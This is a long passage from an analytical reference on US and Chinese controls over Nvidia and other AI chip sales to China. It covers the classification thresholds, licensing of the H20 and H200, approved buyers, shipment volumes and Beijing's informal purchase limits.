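| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Both categories exclude a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if it is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". A gaming or workstation card below that line is therefore exempt whatever its density. This exemption now matters more to Chinese buyers than any other.

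Exporters can ship some chips without a licence if they first notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), unless BIS responds by requiring one. This route covers data-centre chips in 3A090.b and gaming or workstation chips at or above 4,800. BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* extends it to computers that contain such chips.

### Four chips worked through

The calculations below use the makers' published speeds for 16-bit arithmetic. The 8-bit speeds give the same totals.

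| Chip | Trillion operations a second | TPP | Logic silicon (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | below both categories |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 12,032 | not needed | not needed | above the 3A090.a line |

The thresholds of 4,800 for TPP and 5.92 for density look odd because BIS set them just below the scores of the A100, a chip Nvidia released in 2020.

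Nvidia could sell the H20 without permission because its TPP of 2,368 was 32 points below 3A090.b's lower limit of 2,400. Had the chip been 1.4 per cent faster, Nvidia would have needed permission.

The 910C is in the table only for comparison, since Huawei does not seek US permission to sell it in China. Its calculating speed, measured by TPP, is about three-quarters of the H200's and five times the H20's, which helps explain why Beijing could turn the H20 away. But TPP, like a count in H100-equivalents, overstates the 910C's performance because it leaves out memory and software.

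### When a foundry has to classify the chip

A foundry must rely on its customer for much of what it knows about a chip's performance, and a Chinese designer could understate that performance to get the chip made in Taiwan. BIS therefore requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and that its designer intends it for data centres.

They can overcome the presumption if a designer that BIS has approved or authorised certifies the chip's figures, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

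Designers with a Chinese parent company cannot get authorised status. In November 2026 BIS also closed some of the remaining routes for designers in countries that need a licence for advanced chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the change also disrupts designers in Israel, unless BIS has already approved them. It pushes Chinese designers further towards SMIC, whose capacity is scarce.

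### Destination, buyer and use

Any chip in 3A090.a or 3A090.b needs a licence, or one of the few exceptions, to go to China, Hong Kong, Macau or many other countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists as security risks. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to this group because of the risk of diversion, in which chips reach buyers or countries that the rules do not allow. Companies with an American parent can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the sale.

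A Chinese company cannot avoid the control by taking delivery elsewhere, because BIS also requires a licence when the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). Sales of controlled chips to ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary therefore need a licence. Before November, it could lawfully rent Nvidia chips owned by others. BIS now requires a licence for chips going to data centres that provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.

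A chip that no other rule controls can still need a licence because of its intended use. Since 2022 BIS has required a licence for certain less powerful items when the exporter knows they will go into a supercomputer in China. The regulations define a supercomputer by its total computing speed within a limited space.

If an export requires a licence, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to export advanced chips to China. It now reviews applications for some of these chips, including the H200, case by case under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The change made licences easier to get, but the H200 is still a controlled chip.

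### Why density replaced link speed

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS included connection speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other, and slow links leave the processors idle.

Nvidia made the A800 by slowing the A100's chip-to-chip links from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 by slowing the H100's from 900 to 400. Neither change reduced TPP, so Chinese companies could legally buy a chip with an H100's full calculating speed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software written to work around the slower links.

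In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition, and both chips fell under the control on TPP alone. In one reply to comments, BIS stated that it had kept the transfer-rate measure, but the control text contains no such measure.

BIS added performance density to the rule because a limit on TPP alone would have left another workaround. If Nvidia split an H100 into four smaller chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 limit, and a buyer could link four of them to match the original. But each chip would also have a quarter of the silicon, so its performance density would still be 19.4, far above the 5.92 threshold, and it would fall under 3A090.a.

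The density test does not apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600. If an H100 were divided into ten smaller chips, each would have a TPP of 1,583 and none would need a licence. The seller would have to package ten chips instead of one, and the buyer would have to connect ten times as many, which uses more power and slows training.

For a data-centre chip, the thresholds also set a minimum silicon area. A chip just under 2,400 TPP needs at least 750 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2. Above 2,400 the density limit drops to 1.6, which requires at least 1,500 square millimetres, but a chipmaking machine can print at most about 858 in one piece. The H20 was therefore close to the fastest single-piece data-centre chip that Nvidia could sell under these limits. It had the same 814-square-millimetre area as an H100 and 15 per cent of its speed.

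### What the measures miss

The classification test's most important omission is memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. To generate text, a chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, again for each new word or piece of a word, so the processor often spends much of its time waiting for data. The test counted the H20 as a weak chip because its TPP was much lower than the H100's, but it was good at running finished models because it could read 4 terabytes a second, more than the H100's 3.35.

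Washington reacted in April 2025 by blocking the H20 and limiting memory bandwidth to 1.4 terabytes a second, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Latest AI Chip For China Finds Few Takers*. The government notified Nvidia directly and did not write the limit into 3A090. An H20 can read a model with 70 gigabytes of parameters at most 57 times a second, while a chip at the new limit can read it at most 20 times. Each reading can serve many users, so these are not limits on total output, but every user waits about three times as long for an answer.

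Memory will probably matter more with time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. Memory therefore limits a growing share of work, and TPP does not measure it.

The same trend makes a fixed TPP limit stricter each year. If BIS leaves the limit at 4,800, the performance of the most powerful chips relative to the best legal chip will double about every 17 months. Nvidia complains, accurately, that the controls already cover gaming products nearly half a decade old. The RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300. Whether this makes the controls outdated depends on their purpose. If the government wants to widen its lead, a limit that gets stricter without revision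 serves that goal.

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the policy change on the H200 could shrink the gap between the best controlled chip and the best chip China can buy from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The first figure is 6.7 times the second, and the H200's TPP is also 6.7 times the H20's, so the estimate appears to compare Nvidia's fastest chip with the H20 and then with the H200. The smaller gap depends on both governments letting the H200 through, which they had not done by December 2026.

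TPP also measures each chip separately. Seven H20s together have slightly more TPP than one H200 and nearly six times its memory bandwidth. A buyer with enough money, electricity and good links between chips can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, as Huawei does with its 384-chip CloudMatrix.

The supercomputer control covers part of this gap. It applies to systems that reach 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a hall of 400 square metres with a three-metre ceiling. About 1,900 RTX 5090 cards, each running at about 105 trillion operations a second, would reach that speed. But an operator can spread the cards over a larger space or add more after delivery. One company told BIS that Chinese sites could quietly grow past the limit and that exporters would struggle to notice.

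### Chips built to fit

Nvidia has adapted its products to each version of the rules, and officials in Washington or Beijing have then cut off most of the resulting trade.

| Chip | How Nvidia fitted it to the rules | What then limited sales |
|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | Links of 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600 | US rule of October 2023 |
| H20 | TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 | US block of April 2025, then Chinese discouragement |
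| RTX Pro 6000D | Memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes a second, below 1,400 | Chinese order to cancel, September 2025 |
| RTX Pro 5500 | Workstation card, so exempt below a TPP of 4,800 | Nvidia's own production |

The A800, H800 and H20 each lasted about a year or less before Washington stopped them. The RTX Pro 6000D failed for other reasons. Asia Financial reported that it cost around 50,000 yuan, more than twice the price of a smuggled RTX 5090, which performed better. The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases* reports that ByteDance and Alibaba were reluctant to order it even before Chinese regulators told companies to cancel.

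A year later, the same companies placed large orders for a similar chip. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards at about $11,400 each, a total of over $35 billion, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Chinese orders totaled more than 6 million cards. Buyers mainly want them for inference. They accepted a weaker Nvidia chip because they had run short of computing power and no longer expected Washington to allow better ones soon.

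The RTX Pro 5500 has 84 gigabytes of memory and as many processing cores as the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*. The United States bars the RTX 5090 from China, and Nvidia's published figures give it a TPP of about 6,700. Since the new card has the same number of cores, Nvidia must have cut its TPP by at least 28 per cent to get below 4,800.

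The card's exemption also depends on how Nvidia designs and markets it, regardless of how the buyer uses it. Three of the largest data-centre operators in China are buying millions of these cards, almost certainly not for designers' workstations. BIS could close this gap by considering the buyer's use as well. It could also apply a lower limit to workstation cards, although that would affect ordinary professional users.

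### Whether this legal trade undoes the separation

In early December 2026 the trade consisted mostly of orders and planned deliveries. Nvidia had told customers to expect samples that month and commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion*. The latest delivery estimate dated from early November. Stockton's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* cites a Bloomberg report that buyers would receive tens of thousands of cards over the next few months. The buyers expected about 700,000 by the end of 2027.

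Each card adds at most about 0.3 H100-equivalents, because its TPP is below 4,800 and the H100's is 15,832. The table compares the possible totals with the Institute for Progress's projection of 8.8 million H100-equivalents for China at the end of 2027.

| Cards reaching China | H100-equivalents, at most | Compared with the projection |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 (expected by the end of 2027) | 210,000 | 2% |
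| 3 million (the most Nvidia can make in 2027) | 910,000 | 10% |
| 6 million (all reported Chinese orders) | 1.8 million | 21% |

At the expected volume, this legal trade does not undo the separation of the Chinese market. Chinese companies already bought more than a million graphics cards for AI in 2026, and domestic chipmakers still sold what they could produce. Filling the orders in full could undo it, since that would supply more computing power than Chinese companies rented abroad in 2026. But the orders probably overstate demand, because buyers who expect to receive a twentieth of what they order have good reason to order more than they need.

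Nvidia limits the volume by giving much of its TSMC capacity to Rubin, its next generation of data-centre chips, which earns more in other markets. If demand for Rubin weakened, Nvidia could make more cards for China without a US licence or Beijing's approval, until BIS changed the thresholds or Beijing told buyers to cancel again.

The expected trade looks larger in money than in computing power. At $11,000 each, 700,000 cards would bring Nvidia about $7.7 billion, or 55 billion yuan. That equals more than a third of the Chinese AI chip market in 2024. If the market grows steadily, as in the forecast CITIC cited, the same amount would be about a tenth of sales in 2027.

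The cards also set a reference price for domestic chips. If a card with a TPP of nearly 4,800 costs $11,400, a 910C, which has two and a half times the TPP, is worth about $28,500 on calculating speed alone, before the buyer deducts the cost of moving its software. But a company receiving 1 per cent of its order cannot use that price to bargain with Huawei.

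## How Washington licenses sales to Chinese buyers

According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, an application for a licence to sell a controlled AI chip in China must include a purchase order or equivalent contract, which can be conditional on BIS approving the sale. Nvidia therefore needs a named customer and a quantity before officials will consider its application, and cannot ask for general permission to sell in China.

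BIS shares applications with other departments, including Defense and State. They approved about 69.9 per cent of applications involving China in the 2022 fiscal year, Reuters' Shepardson reported. These applications took 77 days on average, compared with about 40 for all applications. The figures cover every type of controlled product and end just before the first AI chip controls, so they are a poor guide to Nvidia's chances of approval.

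Officials review each type of export under a set policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse a sale unless the applicant gives a strong reason for an exception. Under case-by-case review, there is no default answer, and they weigh the buyer, the use and the terms of the sale. The policy also affects whether companies apply, because they rarely prepare applications they expect to lose. For that reason, BIS forecast 100 more applications a year when it moved the H200 to case-by-case review.

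### The H20 reversal

The Commerce Department blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence, without changing the published thresholds. The regulations let BIS impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, so investors may learn of it only when the company discloses it.

In July the department said it would grant licences after all. Nvidia then agreed to pay the government part of its revenue from the sales. The Verge put the share at 15 per cent, according to UA.News' *US allows Nvidia chip sales to company with empty office in China*. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, also won approval to sell its MI308 chip.

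The payment raised a legal question, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the law that gives BIS its powers bars fees for licence applications. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* suggests that Congress may want to assess whether the government has authority to take the money. It also reports that some former officials objected to trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions, since Washington had previously refused to negotiate export controls with Beijing.

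US policy on the H20 changed between April and July, although the chip and its likely buyers did not. A Chinese chipmaker that planned in May to replace the H20 lost the protection of US export restrictions two months later. It kept the opportunity mainly because Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20.

### The rule for the H200

According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China and that the US government would take 25 per cent. The BIS rule took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS did not have to ask for public comment first because the law exempts export control rules from that step.

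The rule moves a chip to case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well inside both limits, at 15,832 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X barely fits, with a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit to include that chip. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is far above the limit. The limits are meant to keep China about two generations behind, but, like the classification thresholds, they apply to each chip separately.

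Only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau get the easier review. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that BIS still applies a presumption of denial to shipments from other countries and to chips that a Chinese company wants for a site abroad. ByteDance therefore has a better chance of a licence for H200s in Beijing than for the same chips in Malaysia.

The applicant must also certify that the sale meets several conditions.

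**The 50 per cent cap.** The total computing power that a chipmaker exports to China in a given chip may be no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers in the same chip. BIS wants to prevent China from receiving more than the United States has. The cap also discourages chips designed only for China, because a chip with no American sales cannot be exported there under this rule.

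The cap on sales to China is looser than it sounds because it is based on all American sales since a chip first shipped. Nvidia's cap for the H200 therefore reflects sales going back to 2024. Each model also has its own cap, with no limit on the total across models. The older H100 meets the performance limits too, so Nvidia could sell it alongside the H200 and give China more computing power without exceeding either cap.

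The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that production for China will not take foundry capacity from chips for American users. These requirements protect American AI companies that are waiting for processors. To judge the claim about foundry capacity, officials would have to know what TSMC would otherwise have made. The H200 and Blackwell use closely related TSMC processes, so a strict official could find that almost any newly made H200 displaces a better chip. A lenient official could instead accept Nvidia's assurance about normal delivery times.

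The Bureau of Industry and Security bars sales for military use and to companies on its Entity List. The buyer must explain how it will secure the chips and check its cloud customers. The exporter must also name remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

Nvidia has to get most of this information from the buyer, and American officials need Beijing's cooperation to inspect a data centre in China. The condition also depends on BIS keeping its blacklist up to date. At a hearing in July 2026, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that BIS had added no Chinese company since October, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. The certification refers to BIS's lists and definitions, not to the Pentagon's list of companies it links to China's military.

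**Testing in the United States.** An independent American laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence application states, which prevents a seller from shipping a stronger chip under an approved name. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch. The test cannot detect how the buyer later uses the chips. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, which suspends case-by-case review until the exporter finds another.

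The United States charges a 25 per cent tariff on the H200 chips that Nvidia sells to China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to bring them into the United States before exporting them to China, so the government collects the tariff when they arrive. An import duty avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, which is probably why the administration did not repeat the arrangement it used for the H20. If many chips ship, the revenue gives Washington a financial reason to keep approving sales.

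The tariff also helps Chinese chipmakers. In the earlier invented example, if Nvidia passed the full tariff on to buyers, the most a chipmaker could charge for the domestic chip would rise from 90,000 yuan to 120,000.

Nvidia could lose an approved sale if it fails to meet any one of these conditions, and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns exporters that certifying them carries legal risk.

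### Who received approval

Nearly three months after Trump's announcement, a Commerce official told a House hearing that the department had not approved any H200 sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*. Nvidia later said the process had taken more than half a year. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

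Licensing decisions are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that, through May 2026, Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips in China and BIS had approved more than 879,000.

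The figures below for individual buyers come from Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* and Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. The row for other buyers is the total minus these figures.

| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | 100% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | 100% |
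| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100% |
| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 | about 8% |
| Other buyers | about 2.25 million | about 607,000 | about 27% |
| Total | 3.4 million | more than 879,000 | about 26% |

The size of Alibaba's request is a more likely explanation for why it got so little than the Pentagon's list. Alibaba wanted more chips than BIS approved for all buyers together. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025 and received everything it asked for. The Pentagon briefly listed Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026, withdrew the list, and named them again in June, after the approvals.

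Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's, according to Washington Post figures in Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*. The remaining 300,000 or so would be AMD MI325Xs. To export them all within the cap, Nvidia would need to have shipped about 1.16 million H200s to American customers, and AMD about 600,000 MI325Xs.

The approved chips amount to nearly one million H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as Chinese companies rented abroad in 2026. If they had all reached China, the Chinese market would have been much less separate.

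### How many chips shipped

Few of them did, and none had by mid-May. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that a "very small quantity of chips" had shipped, which he called trivial (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, was more concerned, pointing out in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) that Kessler left open the possibility of more sales.

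Sales then grew. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That was about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue, up from less than 1 per cent in the previous quarter. Nvidia did not disclose how much of the $2.4 billion came from the H200, according to Financial Express.

If Nvidia's H200 sales in the quarter came to $2.4 billion, at an assumed $25,000 per chip, it sold about 96,000 of them. That is a sixth of the number it had approval to sell by May, and about 2 per cent of China's estimated computing power for 2026. Reuters reported in Financial Express that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months, which is consistent with this total.

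The report that 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, but Nvidia's licensed sales to China over the two quarters were less than $3.5 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of these chips as sold, or the count is too high.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason.

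Several explanations are possible. *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia had told American regulators in August that the Chinese government was restricting some H200 sales. BIS had tightened its rules on foreign data centres the day before Kress spoke. Jensen Huang, the company's strongest advocate of selling to China, had resigned as chief executive on 12 November after reports of affairs, one of them with a Chinese executive whom American officials link to a Chinese spy agency. On 17 November Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls, which suggests the scrutiny in Washington played some part.

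### Doubts about the approved buyers

*Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Business Times, examines several of the approved companies. One was New Matrix, a 17-month-old company that BIS had cleared to assemble H200s into servers. Its listed address in Beijing was an empty office, and the property managers had no record of the company. Corporate records link its owners to Wise Road, a private equity fund that BIS blacklisted in 2024 for helping the Chinese government acquire companies with sensitive chip technology. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for firms linked to the fund.

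The reporters found a similarly deserted office at the address of Maginfra, another server assembler. Analysts believed the company was an offshoot of Inspur, a large server maker that BIS had blacklisted for working with the Chinese military. The two companies share staff and patents.

The article also names two approved buyers with military connections through their owners or business partners. Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology runs part of its business from a data centre owned by a cloud company that works for a provincial defence bureau. Shanghai Jiatang grew out of Datang Telecom, which supplies the Chinese military.

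No one has shown publicly that the chips for New Matrix or Maginfra went to a banned user. An empty office is not proof of diversion, because a new assembler may do its work in another company's factory. But if Inspur did the work under Maginfra's name, the screening failed even if every chip reached the customer named on the licence. BIS's blacklist names particular companies, so a new company with the same staff can pass a check against it.

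According to the committee's data, Nvidia had also applied to sell 40,000 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, a company with ties to the Chinese executive in the Huang affair. Mast called New Matrix and Maginfra "fake companies".

After Mast released the data, the Commerce Department responded that its approach followed the January rule, which "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants, Goel reports. It also noted that Nvidia and AMD had stated in every application that the sale posed little risk of diversion, according to Attack of the Fanboy. This is a weak defence, because the companies would profit from the sales. The department did not explain in its response how BIS had checked New Matrix.

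### Investing when licences depend on discretion

Washington changed its policy three times in eight months, with the H20 block, its reversal and the H200 announcement. None of these changes required a vote in Congress or a period of public comment. A chip takes years to design and sell, so the policy at the time of an investment is weak evidence of what the policy will be when the chip reaches customers.

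Trump's H200 announcement didn't seem to worry investors in Moore Threads, who kept bidding up its shares for several days. They may have expected Beijing to keep the chips out, as it largely did.

The invented company in the earlier example would lose money only if the market were open for more than about 21 months, or 44 per cent of its four years of sales. Legal H200 deliveries to China lasted months rather than years and were too small to open the market. Washington's policy changes have so far cost domestic chipmakers much less than the headlines implied.

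An investor can learn more from Nvidia's reported sales than from licence announcements. The first confirmed deliveries came about seven months after Trump's announcement, and most of the approved chips never shipped. The delay might be shorter next time because export licences normally last four years, so Nvidia may be able to resume sales under those it already holds. However, BIS can suspend or revoke them without notice. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned, following lobbying by Trump. Huang again argued to Congress on 1 December that Nvidia should be able to sell in China.

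A higher performance limit would be a greater threat to domestic chipmakers than more H200 licences. Nvidia has asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips in China, and the administration has never agreed, but BIS could raise the 21,000 TPP limit as quickly as it set it. A Blackwell chip has roughly two and a half times the H200's TPP, so selling it in China would lower the most that domestic chipmakers can charge much further.

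Officials and legislators disagree about whether to restrict chip exports further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict AI chip exports to China, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026). Meeks plans more public hearings once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Congress would take much longer to repeal a law than BIS takes to change a rule, so a law limiting BIS's discretion would be worth more to investors in Chinese chipmakers than another refused licence.

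## How Beijing controls purchases of Nvidia chips

By May 2026 the US government had approved sales of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, but hardly any had reached the mainland. Nvidia had chips in stock and the companies wanted them, but the Chinese government had not agreed to the purchases. Since the summer of 2025, Chinese companies have in practice needed their own government's consent as well as an American licence to buy Nvidia's data-centre chips.

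The American controls are mostly public, since BIS publishes its thresholds, licence conditions and reasons. Chinese officials usually give companies instructions in private, and outsiders learn of them from unnamed sources in the Financial Times, Reuters or The Information. An investor therefore cannot look up which chips Beijing allows, how many, or for how long.

### Who gives the instructions

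The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, decides on H200 purchases case by case, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. In December 2025, officials from the NDRC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the chip industry, asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they expected to need and for what, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

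The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, handles security complaints and has given the big internet companies some of their most direct orders. Customs officers inspect shipments at the ports.

| Measure | Who uses it | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning Nvidia about security risks in the H20, July 2025 | Cyberspace Administration | Official announcement |
| Finding that Nvidia broke competition law, September 2025 | Market regulator | Official announcement |
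| Telling companies not to buy the H20, from August 2025 | Several agencies | Press reports |
| Order to stop testing and buying the RTX Pro 6000D, September 2025 | Cyberspace Administration | Press reports |
| Port inspections for Nvidia chips, autumn 2025 | Customs | Press reports |
| Domestic chips only in new state-funded data centres, November 2025 | Central government | Press reports |
| Cheaper electricity for users of domestic chips, 2025 | Chinese authorities | Press reports |
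| Case-by-case approval of H200 purchases, 2026 | NDRC | Press reports |

The limits on purchases are known only from press reports. Neither of the two official announcements bars Chinese companies from buying anything. The competition finding concerned Nvidia's acquisition of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, and came just before the order on the RTX Pro 6000D, as The Decoder noted. The NDRC and the industry ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about the H200.

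Some public evidence supports the reports. Very few H200s had shipped by July 2026, despite the American licences, and an Nvidia spokesperson blamed "China's own limit on US imports" for part of the company's losses there, according to The Indian Express. Beijing's general policy is therefore fairly certain, but the exact limits are much less so.

The ban on Nvidia chips in state-funded data centres is the strictest measure, because it reserves those buyers for domestic chipmakers whatever Nvidia charges. MetaX, a Chinese chipmaker, sells to public computing platforms of this kind. The electricity subsidy makes domestic chips cheaper to run. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* reports that it covers up to 50 per cent of energy costs for companies that buy chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

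The price ceiling formula from earlier in this reference gives a rough value for this subsidy. A chip that draws one kilowatt for four years uses about 35,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost 21,000 yuan at an assumed price of 0.6 yuan each. Halving that bill lets the domestic maker charge about 10,500 yuan more for the chip. In the invented example, this would raise the chip's open-market price ceiling from 90,000 yuan to about 100,000. Closing the market to Nvidia raised the ceiling further, to 120,000 yuan.

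### The H20 and the order to stop testing

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington said it would license H20 exports, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible "back doors" in the chip, or hidden ways to track or disable it. American legislators had proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, partly on the grounds that it was a security risk. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia Thrown Out of China* (2025) adds that remarks by US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick helped them argue for domestic chips. He had said that Washington was selling China only Nvidia's fourth-best product. Nvidia stopped producing the H20 in August.

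Security was probably not the main reason, because a year later Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import Nvidia's much more powerful H200.

In September the Cyberspace Administration told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, the other chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips and had begun tests with server suppliers, according to Euro2day's *Απαγόρευσε η Κίνα τη χρήση τσιπ τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της Nvidia*, a Greek version of the Financial Times report. One technology executive told the Financial Times that companies had hoped for new Nvidia supplies if relations with Washington improved, but were now all working on a domestic system.

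Regulators gave the order after concluding that domestic chips had become comparable to the Nvidia models on sale in China. According to Maruccia's *China orders local tech giants to stop smuggling Nvidia GPUs*, the regulators had consulted Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, and senior officials believed that Chinese companies could make enough chips. All four companies make AI chips, so they had a commercial interest in the regulators' conclusion.

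The officials had a case on performance, since Huawei's Ascend 910C calculates much faster than the H20, but they were wrong about quantity. In September 2026 Huawei acknowledged that it could not make enough AI chips to meet domestic demand, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips*.

Customs officers enforced the order by checking shipments at major ports, first for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D and later for other advanced chips, the Financial Times reported in October 2025. The Ministry of State Security may have worked against them. EconoTimes cites a New York Times report that the ministry had helped Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips for at least two years.

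### The H200 from refusal to small quotas

The H200 was a more serious test of the policy, because no domestic chip matched it. By the end of December 2025 Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. At the reported price of about $27,000 each, the orders were worth about $54 billion, or 380 billion yuan. Total sales in the Chinese AI chip market would be about 350 billion yuan in 2026 if the market grows steadily to the size that CITIC's letter forecasts for 2029.

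Nvidia hoped to deliver the first 40,000 to 80,000 chips by mid-February 2026. Chinese officials had not yet approved any purchases and were discussing whether to require buyers to purchase a set ratio of domestic chips with each order, according to The Tech Portal's *Nvidia gears up to resume AI chip sales to China from 2026* (2025).

Such a ratio would use demand for Nvidia's chips to sell its competitors' chips. In the invented example, a domestic chip is worth 90,000 yuan to a buyer who can get Nvidia's. If its maker charged 120,000 yuan and the ratio were one to one, the buyer would lose 30,000 yuan on each domestic chip but might accept the loss to get an Nvidia chip. The ratio would in effect tax Nvidia's customers and give the money to domestic chipmakers.

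Beijing at first refused to let companies buy Nvidia chips, but in July The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission for limited numbers. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, the chips were for training models, approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference.

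*Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that companies also had to explain why a domestic chip would not meet their needs. Nvidia's American customers, by contrast, do not have to justify choosing Nvidia.

The first deliveries followed in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. By November several large internet companies had each obtained about that number. That many chips can do useful work, since DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 weaker H800s. But according to Mathur in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, Washington had licensed 75,000 H200s for ByteDance alone, so Beijing had let the company receive less than a seventh of the number Washington allowed.

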